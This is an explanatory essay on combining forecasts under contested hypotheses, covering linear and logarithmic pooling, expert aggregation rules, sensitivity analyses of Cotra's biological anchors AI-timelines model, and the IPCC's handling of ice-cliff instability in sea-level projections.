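Forecasters often publish a single "best estimate" without saying what it is best for. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed why this matters by simulating an asset with a volatile price. A statistician who knew the process behind the price forecast its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the price was usually well below its mean. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86.

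Gneiting explains that the best forecast depends on how errors are penalised. The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error. If that proportional penalty is steeper in one direction than the other, the best forecast is a different percentile, determined by the ratio of the two penalty rates.

A forecaster can use the ratio to judge how much the microtubule hypothesis matters. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before powerful AI arrives, and each year of being late is 19 times as bad as each year of being early. Its best target is the 5th percentile of the arrival date. If the date depended only on the compute requirement, the 5th percentile would correspond to about 10^13.4 FLOP/s. Dropping the microtubule hypothesis would then move the target by about four days, so this government has little reason to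 argue over whether the weight should be 1% or 0.1%.

Suppose a company wants to buy a computer and be 99% sure it is fast enough to match a brain. It needs the 99th percentile, so its purchase could depend entirely on whether the weight is 0.9% or 1.1%. If a decision depends on a difference that nobody can judge, it is better to change the question. The company could look at the probability that each machine within its budget is fast enough. A machine running at 10^22 FLOP/s would have about a 98.8% chance of being fast enough, and changing the weight from 0.9% to 1.1% changes that by only 0.2 percentage points.

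The arithmetic mean suits someone whose costs rise in proportion to FLOP/s without limit, such as a funder who has promised to pay for a brain-matching machine however large it has to be, but nobody makes such a promise. If the funder stops paying at 10^22 FLOP/s, the average amount she pays for falls from 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP/s to about 1.8 × 10^20. This budget limit removes almost all of the 1% hypothesis's contribution to the average, though the hypothesis still accounts for more than half of what is left.

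### Other ways to combine the hypotheses

The main alternative to the linear pool is the logarithmic pool. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls these two by far the most studied methods. In a logarithmic pool the forecaster multiplies the distributions instead of adding them, with each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

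p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × p₃(x)^w₃

When the curves are multiplied, a very low value on any one of them can bring the product close to zero. The spike-based curve is about 10^31 times lower at 10^27 FLOP/s than at its centre, and raising the curve to the power 0.89 still leaves a factor of about 10^28. The product is therefore practically zero at 10^27 FLOP/s, even though the microtubule curve peaks there. With three normal curves of equal width, the result is one normal curve of the same width centred on 10^15.6 FLOP/s.

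The pool is centred at 10^15.6, which is not the centre of any of the three hypotheses. It is also as narrow as each of their curves, so the disagreement between them adds no uncertainty. The pool gives a probability of about four in a hundred million that the requirement exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s, while the mixture gives 2.6%.

A forecaster could also draw a single normal curve with the mixture's mean and standard deviation. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance between their centres, here 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1. The microtubule hypothesis has 1% of the weight but contributes 1.3 of the 4.6, or 28% of the variance.

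| | Mixture | Logarithmic pool | One fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^15.2 | 10^15.6 | 10^15.6 |
| Probability below 10^13 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Probability above 10^21 | 2.6% | 0.000004% | 0.6% |
| Probability above 10^25 | 1.0% | practically zero | 0.0006% |
| Arithmetic mean (FLOP/s) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^20 |

The fitted normal curve is symmetrical, so it represents a possibility far above the centre by spreading probability both ways. The forecaster ends up with an 11% chance that the brain needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s, a range none of her hypotheses favours, and almost no chance of the 10^27 she meant to include. A chart of the fitted curve would be easier to read than one with three peaks, but *Forecast combinations* counts it as an advantage of the linear pool that it can be lopsided and have several peaks even when each part is a normal curve.

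The logarithmic pool makes sense when the estimates being combined measure the same thing. Tammet and colleagues describe two test runs of the same AI model, one with 12 failures in 20 tasks and the other with 18 in 20. Each run gives a distribution for the model's failure rate, and the logarithmic pool of the two is exactly the distribution that a run with 15 failures in 20 would have given. But the spike-based and microtubule figures for the brain's computing speed come from incompatible accounts of how the brain works, and neither account supports a value between the two figures.

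### Ten experts who disagree

Pooling several people's probabilities for the same claim is harder. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that microtubules do large-scale computation, and one says 90% while nine say 0.1%. The arithmetic average is 9.1% and the median is 0.1%.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% is odds of 9, and 0.1% is odds of about 0.001. Multiplying the ten odds and taking the tenth root gives odds of about 0.0025, or a probability of about 0.25%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

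The choice of rule matters much less for moderate probabilities. In an example from *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Their average is 35% and their geometric mean of odds is 31%. The panel's two answers, 9.1% and 0.25%, by contrast, differ by a factor of 37. If the forecaster gave microtubules a weight of 9.1% in her mixture, and took that weight from the spike-based estimate, the mean date would move by about two years. A weight of 0.25% would move it by less than three weeks.

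Defenders of the geometric mean of odds say that an average all but ignores the difference between small probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that logarithmic pooling takes experts seriously when they give something a low probability. If the nine sceptics changed their answers from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average would fall from 9.1% to 9.0%, and the geometric mean of odds from 0.25% to 0.03%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example that pools 0.1% with 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3% and the average is 25%, so under averaging, one person who says "fifty-fifty" for lack of a better answer can outweigh a specialist.

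This sensitivity is also a weakness. We can't tell from an expert's record whether she should have said 0.1% or 0.01%, but choosing one over the other changes the pooled answer eightfold. If one expert says 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the others say.

Another point in favour of the geometric mean is that, when experts agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether they update before pooling or after. Suppose all ten experts agree that an experimental result is twice as likely if the claim is true. Each doubles her odds, so the geometric mean of the odds also doubles, to about 0.5%. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and *Combining probability distributions* (2015) lists it among the reasons for the popularity of logarithmic pooling. The average doesn't have this property, since it comes to 9.7% if the experts update first and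 16.7% if the original average is updated instead.

The gap appears because the forecaster kept the experts' weights equal. If she treats each expert as a hypothesis, the supporter should gain weight after the result, because the supporter expected it more than the others did. With this adjustment, the average is 16.7% in either order.

The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If the forecaster thinks one of the ten reads the evidence correctly but has no idea which, she is in the position of the person asked about Cambridge, and the average is correct. If all ten have read the same studies and their answers differ only because people are bad at putting numbers on their opinions, some middle value of the odds is a better guide.

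The third possibility is that the supporter knows something the others don't. Tammet and colleagues give a formula for combining reports that start from the same prior probability and rest on independent evidence. It multiplies the reported odds and divides out the extra copies of the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once. Extended to ten experts who all started at 0.1%, the formula gives the supporter's 90%, because the nine sceptics have learned nothing and their reports don't change the result. The same ten reports can therefore justify a combined estimate of 0.25%, 9.1% or 90%. For microtubules, 90% is hard to defend, since the experiments are published and the critics have read them.

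### Which rule forecasts best?

Researchers can also test the rules on questions whose answers they later learn. They usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The best-known evidence for working with odds comes from a forecasting tournament in which more than 1,300 people made predictions about 69 geopolitical events. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) averaged the logarithms of the forecasters' odds, then pushed the result away from 50% by an amount set by one parameter. This method beat several widely used ones.

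A later study of tournaments from the same programme suggests why the push helps. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by cancelling random errors, and they point out that it often leaves the answer too close to 50%. Someone who means 1% has far more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors raise the average of small probabilities. This is a reason not to take the panel's 9.1% at face value, although a single reply of 90% isn't the sort of error the researchers had in mind.

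More recent comparisons mostly use language models as the forecasters, and the simple pooling rules score about the same. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasting, the geometric means scored 0.194 and the median 0.197, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts from one AI system and got 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median, while a single forecast scored 0.1182. The median also did slightly better than the mean across 650 questions in *Kairosis* (2024).

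The geometric mean did worse when the forecasters were poor. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about prediction-market questions, 94 of which were settled after the models' training data ended. On those 94, the average scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, where lower is better, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than either. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all three. A rule that pulls forecasts towards 50% will look good when forecasters are confidently wrong, so this result is weak evidence about panels of competent experts.

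In the opposite case, most of the forecasts are good and one has failed. If five runs of a model should all return 95% but one fails and returns 50%, averaging the probabilities lowers the forecast by 9 percentage points, while averaging the log odds lowers it by about 4, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

Good weights made a bigger difference than the choice between simple rules. Two methods that Douven trained on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241 and 0.264 on the 94 later ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs drawn from 70 language models and measured how often a pair's combined forecasts did at least as well as those of a stronger model outside the pair. The plain average did so for 6% of pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 5%. With weights learned from past questions, the linear pool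 did so for 28% and the logarithmic pool for 7%. The learned linear weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct pairs that were too confident overall.

These tests can't settle the panel's disagreement because their questions rarely involve probabilities as low as 0.1%. Satopää and colleagues even replaced every forecast of exactly 0% with 1%, ten times the sceptics' credence, because their model couldn't handle zeros. The Brier score is also insensitive to errors in very small probabilities. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true, forecasting 0.25% instead worsens the expected score by 0.00006, several hundred times less than the margin of error in *ForecastBench*. The tests do show that learned weights beat equal ones, but learning them requires a stock of resolved questions, which disputes about the brain's computing power haven't produced.

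### Why the data can't choose the weights

Statisticians have two standard methods for letting evidence set the weights in a mixture. The first, Bayesian model averaging, starts from a prior weight for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data researchers then observed:

new weight of hypothesis k = (prior weight × probability of the data under k) / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

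To do this calculation, the forecaster needs a probability for the observation under each hypothesis. The microtubule hypothesis doesn't provide one for any observation that bears on AI's compute needs, such as an AI running at 10^14 FLOP/s proving a famous conjecture. The forecaster can make up a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier example of updating on AI progress, but then the weights depend on her judgement again. With no data, Bayesian model averaging returns the weights she started with.

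*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes two further drawbacks of the method. The first is that a hypothesis loses weight for being vague. In the paper's example, a model's parameter is probably between −1 and 1, but the model allows for a much wider range, with a standard deviation of 10. Widening that to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's weight by about 10 or 100. The microtubule estimates run from 10^25 to 10^29 depending on the inputs, so how widely a forecaster spreads them could affect the hypothesis's weight as much as the evidence does.

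The second drawback is that Bayesian model averaging assumes one of the listed hypotheses is true. As data accumulate, it puts all the weight on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, even if all of them are wrong. For the brain, the true answer may well be missing from the list. Learning, or some other process that nobody has quantified, might dominate the computation.

Stacking, the second method, doesn't require any candidate model to be exactly right, and Yao and colleagues recommend it over Bayesian model averaging when none is. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the omitted observation. She repeats this for every observation, then picks the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best average score.

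Stacking needs many observations of what the models predict. Here they predict one number, the computing speed needed to match a brain, and nobody has observed it. Even if we learned it, one observation would be too few. If the requirement turned out to be 10^17 FLOP/s, that value would be about 12 times as likely under the spike-based curve as under the dendritic one. Bayesian model averaging would leave the dendritic hypothesis with a weight of 0.9%, but stacking on a single observation would give it no weight, because all the weight goes to the best-scoring hypothesis.

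A forecaster could get more observations from individual tasks, such as recognising objects or translating a text, but these would count against the high-compute hypotheses whether or not those hypotheses were true. For each task, she could compare the compute an AI needed with the amount the hypotheses would have predicted from the part of the brain that does the job. The comparison would be biased because an AI's success shows only that the compute it used was enough, and AI does the tasks that need the least compute first.

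## What did the weights do to the biological anchors forecast?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is a mixture of hypotheses whose compute estimates lie many orders of magnitude apart. She had no observations from which to learn the weights, so she set them by judgement. Her median date depended far more on the growth of compute, the other half of her model, than on moderate changes to the weights. Forecasters now have six years of evidence about that growth.

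### Six anchors and a reserve

Each anchor is a hypothesis about how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. These are the medians and weights in Cotra's report.

| Anchor | Where the requirement comes from | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Neural-network formula, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
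| Genome | Neural-network formula, one parameter per byte of human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Neural-network formula, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Neural-network formula, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No figure | 10% |

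The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it by three orders of magnitude, partly because GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. For every anchor, she then ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar. She thought some company would already have built a transformative model if that much were enough. She also discounted values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values. These cuts removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

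The genome anchor assumes about 750 million parameters, while the neural network anchors assume about 3 × 10^14. Evolution searched over short genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra was sceptical because, by the same reasoning, a few million dollars should already have bought a model that could learn a new video game within an hour or so, and nobody had one.

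For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the 10^16 seconds since neurons first appeared by 10^25 FLOP/s, the total for all animals alive at any moment. The 10^25 figure assumes that 10^21 ancestors were alive at a time, and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and ran at 10^4 FLOP/s.

She chose the weights from the top down. She first gave 90% to the claim that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, because machines had already learned to recognise objects with vastly less computation than evolution used to produce that ability, and because evolution was wasteful in ways an engineer could avoid. She then gave 80% to the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute, and divided that 80% among the five anchors by how plausible she found each. She wrote that this division depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".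 She thought the 80% could be as low as a third, and that the 10% left over from the first step could defensibly be 25%, though she saw no case for 50%.

For the 10% held in reserve, Cotra's model assumes no transformative AI this century. High-compute hypotheses belong mostly there. One of her reasons for a requirement above the long-horizon anchor was that the human brain might be "much more powerful than we think". Her 10% may therefore already include the 1% that a forecaster wants to give to computation in microtubules.

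Such a hypothesis would raise all six anchors together, so having several doesn't protect the forecast against it. If every neuron performed 10^16 useful operations a second, the lifetime and genome anchors would rise by twelve orders of magnitude and the network anchors by more than twenty. The evolution anchor would rise by about fourteen, since a nematode's 300 or so neurons would run at 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^4. The lowest anchor would be 10^40 FLOP.

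### Leaving out an anchor

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result moves when an input or assumption changes. For a mixture of hypotheses, the simplest version is to leave out one hypothesis, share its weight among the others in proportion to their weights, and recalculate.

This can be done by hand with a rough copy of the forecast. The copy gives each anchor a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on its median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and places the reserve above all of them. The results are approximate because Cotra's own curves differ in width and some are lopsided. The median requirement is 10^35.0 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above the 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 took. The last column converts each change into years using the growth she assumed, 3.6-fold a year, and ignores her limits on how long it could last.

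| Left out | Median requirement | Change in median date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^35.0 | – |
| Lifetime | 10^35.4 | 0.6 years later |
| Short-horizon network | 10^36.3 | 2.3 years later |
| Genome | 10^35.4 | 0.6 years later |
| Medium-horizon network | 10^35.6 | 1.1 years later |
| Long-horizon network | 10^34.3 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Evolution | 10^34.4 | 1.1 years earlier |
| The reserve | 10^34.4 | 1.2 years earlier |
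| Everything except the medium-horizon network | 10^34.5 | 1.0 year earlier |

The last row's result for the original model comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He reports that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's estimates. This is because Cotra put 35% of the weight on the three anchors below the middle one and 35% on everything above it, so their effects cancel out.

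The effects of the other anchors cancel out only at the median. In the rough copy, using the middle anchor alone instead of all the anchors lowers the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^41 FLOP from 18% to 1.5%, and the chance that it is below 10^28 FLOP from about 6% to 1.5%. Someone planning for very early or very late AI would get a different answer from each version.

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of mixing many anchors. The discussion under *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mentions the usual alternative for estimates of a single quantity, weighting each by its precision. Applied to the six curves with equal widths, that rule gives a centre of 10^34.3, close to Cotra's. But the standard deviation shrinks from three orders of magnitude to 1.2, and the chance of a requirement above 10^41 becomes negligible.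 Like the logarithmic pool, the rule suits repeated measurements of one thing, whereas the anchors are rival accounts of what training involves.

### Sweeping a weight

A forecaster can vary a hypothesis's weight across the whole range she considers reasonable, rather than removing the hypothesis, and see how the forecast changes. The reserve is the natural weight to vary because it covers high-compute hypotheses.

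| Weight on the reserve | Median requirement | Change in median date at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10^34.4 | 1.2 years earlier |
| 10% (Cotra's choice) | 10^35.0 | – |
| 11% | 10^35.1 | 7 weeks later |
| 25% | 10^36.4 | 2.5 years later |
| 40% | 10^39.1 | 7.3 years later |
| 50% | None | No median date |

Adding a separate 1% for microtubules has the same effect as raising the reserve from 10% to 11%. Either change delays the median by seven weeks, compared with ten days in the earlier example with three hypotheses, because probability is spread more thinly around Cotra's median and the median has to move further to make up 1%. At the faster growth rate measured since 2020, the delay is about four weeks.

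Large changes to the weights on the ordinary anchors matter much more. The most pessimistic view that Cotra thought defensible puts a third of the probability on the long-horizon anchor and those that require less compute. If a forecaster takes that view and splits the rest equally between evolution and the reserve, the median rises to about 10^41.2, which adds 11 years at 3.6-fold growth. So the finding that the weights barely matter applies to forecasters who keep them roughly balanced around the middle anchor, but not to someone who thinks current methods are fundamentally inadequate.

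In 2022, Alexander changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He raised the lifetime anchor's weight to 20%, dropped the genome anchor, and gave the other four 20% each. He also assumed slower economic growth, a spending limit of 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, slower falls in chip prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. In the rough copy, his weights alone would have moved the median a year earlier, since they are symmetrical around the middle anchor. The delay must have come from the changes to spending, the economy and chip prices.

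### Changing one input at a time

The third kind of analysis changes one input and holds the rest fixed. Alexander attributes the forecast's largest error to its estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms. Cotra put this gain at about 30% (1.3-fold growth), but it turned out to be about 200% (3.0-fold). Dividing her total of 3.6-fold growth by 1.3 gives about 2.8-fold growth in physical compute, while the measured growth was 3.6-fold. The table shows how long it takes to cross twelve orders of magnitude when each input is corrected separately.

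| Inputs corrected | Physical compute | Algorithms | Total | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting both moves the forecast ten years earlier, a shift about seventy times as large as the delay from adding a 1% high-compute hypothesis. Correcting the algorithms alone moves it 8.5 years earlier, which agrees with Alexander's view that fixing this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones.

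Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That meant the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed it would halve more slowly, every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built.

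If she had taken the 1.7 at face value, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for three to four years of the error, and the rest came from the evidence she started with. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Progress is slow on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

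Later estimates are higher still. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, that rate would cover twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

Other modellers kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement but changed other parts of the forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both take the training requirement from the biological anchors method. Davidson's model can therefore give 2043 or 2030 with the same method for the training requirement,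 depending on the growth rates.

AI progress also allows a forecaster to repeat Cotra's cut at the low end. Kaplan says most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that year's largest models took about 10^26 FLOP, six years of threefold annual gains would make this equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is more than the lifetime anchor's median. A forecaster who accepts this assumption and thinks the largest models are not yet transformative could remove all the probability below 7 × 10^28 FLOP. In the rough copy, this raises the median requirement by 0.6 orders of magnitude and delays the date by about seven months at the measured rate.

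### Measuring every input together

Changing inputs one at a time misses how they interact. In the table above, correcting physical compute alone shortens the forecast by 3.7 years and correcting algorithms alone shortens it by 8.5, for a total of 12.2. Correcting both shortens it by only 9.9 years, because the faster rate from one correction leaves less time for the other to remove.

Variance-based analysis, usually in the form of Sobol indices (after the mathematician Ilya Sobol), deals with this by letting every input vary at once. The forecaster gives each input a distribution, calculates the date for many random combinations, and asks what share of the variance in the date comes from each input. For a date T and an input X, the first-order index is

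S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

She calculates the numerator by fixing X at some value, averaging T over all the other inputs, and measuring how much that average varies as X changes. A second index, the total effect, also includes the variance that X produces in combination with other inputs.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thought growth of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year equally likely. She must leave out the reserve, because a date of "never" makes the variance infinite. In the rough copy, uncertainty about the requirement then accounts for about 60% of the variance in the date, growth for 34%, and their interaction for 5%. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* likewise calls the distribution for the training requirement a very important driver of the model's output. This is consistent with Alexander's finding, because the requirement can be highly uncertain even though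 rearranging the weights around the same centre hardly moves the median.

The indices depend on the ranges the forecaster starts with. If she had considered only 3.0-fold and 4.7-fold growth, growth would account for about 15% of the variance, and if she had used a single value, it would account for none. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety lab Apollo Research, called the original model overconfident because it treated variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values that don't change over time. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It would have done so only if the distribution for algorithmic progress had been wide enough to include 3.0-fold growth, and Cotra's evidence gave her little reason to make it that wide.

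Variance also exaggerates the importance of remote hypotheses. Adding a microtubule hypothesis about 21 orders of magnitude above the middle anchor, with a weight of 1%, would increase the variance of the requirement by about a fifth but move the median date by only seven weeks.

### Whether the anchors carry any information

Yudkowsky rejected the structure of Cotra's model, which a sensitivity analysis doesn't test. He argued that a machine designed by people uses computation so differently from a brain that knowing how much the brain uses doesn't help predict how much the machine will need. He expected Cotra's estimates to be "wildly inapplicable" to whatever method first produced human-level AI, which might not involve the quantities she was estimating.

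He also suspected that the model's many adjustable inputs had led to a conventional answer. He cites a half-joking law, which he credits to Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away. The 2020 report's median was about 2050. In 2022, Alexander had a related worry when he noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050.

Some of that agreement comes from the arithmetic. The medians of the lowest and highest anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, but growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that gap in only 23 years. Any set of anchors in the same range would give similar dates, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. The suspicion about adjustable inputs is also hard to dismiss, since different people have got 2030, 2052 and 2065 from versions of the same framework. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors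 that lead to shorter timelines* shows how loosely a forecaster can use the weights. He adjusted his own weights to allow for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model, and told readers to ignore them and look at the final distribution.

As described earlier, Karnofsky answered that the forecast is a soft upper bound because somebody may find a route that takes less compute than Cotra's. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he adds that Platt's law isn't damning. He thinks Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020 looks impressive for a forecast made decades ahead. He concedes that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He opens *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* by saying that he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

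A forecaster who reads the model as a bound needs only the probability that the anchor that requires the most compute would be enough, which Cotra put at 90%. Moving one percentage point to a high-compute hypothesis lowers that to 89%.

Yudkowsky replied that a bound holds only if the compute-heavy route would work. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design with the training methods of the time would stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably work. Events have favoured Karnofsky so far. Alexander finds that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, have mostly held, and AI has gone far beyond GPT-3. This doesn't fully vindicate Yudkowsky's critics, though, because much of the recent progress came from training models to reason at length before answering. Critics of Alexander's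 retrospective argued in 2026 that this was the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had said would upset such forecasts. Alexander thinks it was too small to explain the forecasting model's error.

If transformative AI arrives around 2030, a bound of 2052 was correct but of little help to anyone deciding what to do in the 2020s. Cotra also treated 2052 as a rough central estimate, because she thought the model would overestimate the chance of AI in the next few years and underestimate it after several decades. She expected data and infrastructure to lag behind compute at first, and someone to have found another route by the later decades. If AI does arrive around 2030, that central estimate will have been about twenty years too late.

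Critics of Alexander's retrospective also say it isn't reassuring that the outer anchors cancel out. They argue that the computation of nematodes has no obvious bearing on how much compute an AI needs, and that if the reasoning behind the evolution anchor was unsound, an opposite error at the other end doesn't make the middle anchor sound. The rough copy partly answers this, because leaving out the evolution anchor moves the median date by only about a year, so the forecast depends little on nematodes. But it does depend on the middle anchor, which in turn depends on the horizon length, the quantity Cotra was least sure of. Alexander wasn't sure whether the model had worked as intended or had been lucky.

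The criticism that has held up best came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. He added in passing that its estimate of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses.

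Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters in one forecasting tournament, people with strong records in earlier forecasting, differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Nobody asked them about the training requirement, so the tournament offered no check on the anchors or their weights.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of her report, thought that people who doubt the model should change its inputs and add whatever it leaves out, rather than average its date with those of other forecasts. Two forecasters who do this can see whether they disagree about the weights or the growth rate. The approach works less well for someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that the inputs aren't the right quantities, because no setting of them would express that objection.

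## When should a hypothesis be kept out of the main estimate?

A forecaster who can't choose between weights of 1% and 0.1% for a contested hypothesis can leave it out of her main estimate and report alongside that estimate what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Climate scientists did this with marine ice cliff instability, the disputed theory of collapsing ice cliffs that came up in the sea-level elicitation. Researchers have since tested the theory.

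### Ice cliffs

Floating ice shelves hold back many of Antarctica's glaciers. In *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, DeConto and Pollard (2016) modelled what would happen if warming destroyed those shelves. Meltwater would run into cracks in the shelves and break the shelves apart. Where the ice behind them is more than about 800 metres thick, its exposed edge would stand over 90 metres above the water, and ice isn't strong enough to hold up a cliff that tall. Once the first cliff collapsed, the ice would keep retreating until a new shelf formed or the edge reached shallower ground.

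DeConto and Pollard's main evidence came from past warm periods, when seas stood metres higher than today. Antarctica seems to have supplied 5 to 20 metres of the rise about three million years ago, and 3.5 to 7.5 metres between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. Earlier ice-sheet simulations produced only about 7 metres and 1 metre. With splitting shelves and collapsing cliffs added, the model produced 11.3 metres for the earlier period and 6 to 7.5 for the later one. Under high emissions, the same model projected that Antarctica would add 77 centimetres to sea level by 2100, or 114 (plus or minus 36) when tuned to higher estimates of past seas. Matching the past is only moderate support, because DeConto and Pollard calibrated the model on those periods, and some other process missing from the earlier simulations could explain their shortfall.

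The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, left collapsing cliffs out of the likely range for sea level in *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021). That range covers only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence separately. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and confidence describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Under very high emissions, the likely range is a rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100.

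The chapter gives a separate "low confidence" range of 0.6 to 1.6 metres, with a 95th percentile of 2.3 metres. It also describes a "storyline" of how the sea could rise that far, in which ice shelves break up early, cliffs fail and Greenland melts faster than expected. In this storyline, Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica is the best place to watch for early signs.

The IPCC built the low-confidence range without assigning weights to the methods. It used a probability box, or p-box, which takes several distributions and records the lowest and highest value that any of them gives for each percentile. The range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd. The table shows the 17th and 83rd percentiles, in metres under very high emissions, for the main projection, the cliff model and the structured expert judgement on ice sheets by Bamber and his colleagues.

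| Year | Main projection | Cliff model | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.63–1.01 | 0.82–1.19 | 0.70–1.61 |
| 2150 | 1.0–1.9 | 2.6–4.8 | 1.2–2.9 |

The 1.6 metres for 2100 therefore came from the experts, and the cliff model mattered mostly after 2100. Including it increased the upper estimate for 2300 from 6.8 metres to 16.

### What later studies found

According to Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, DeConto and Pollard's 2021 update cut their estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 from as much as 1 metre to about 0.35 metres, and the IPCC's figures for ice-cliff instability match the lower number.

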